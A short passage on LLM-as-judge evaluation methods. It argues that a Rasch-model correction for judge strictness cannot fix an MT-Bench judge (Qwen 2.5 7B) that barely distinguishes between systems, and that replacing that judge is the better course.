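The correction also assumes that a judge is equally strict with every system. *Rating the Raters* (2026), which applies Rasch models to LLM judges, treats a poor fit as information about the judges or the questions, not as a reason to adjust the Rasch model. The MT-Bench scores fit poorly in one respect, because one judge, Qwen 2.5 7B, barely distinguishes between the systems. Correcting for its strictness wouldn't change that, so it would be better to replace this judge.
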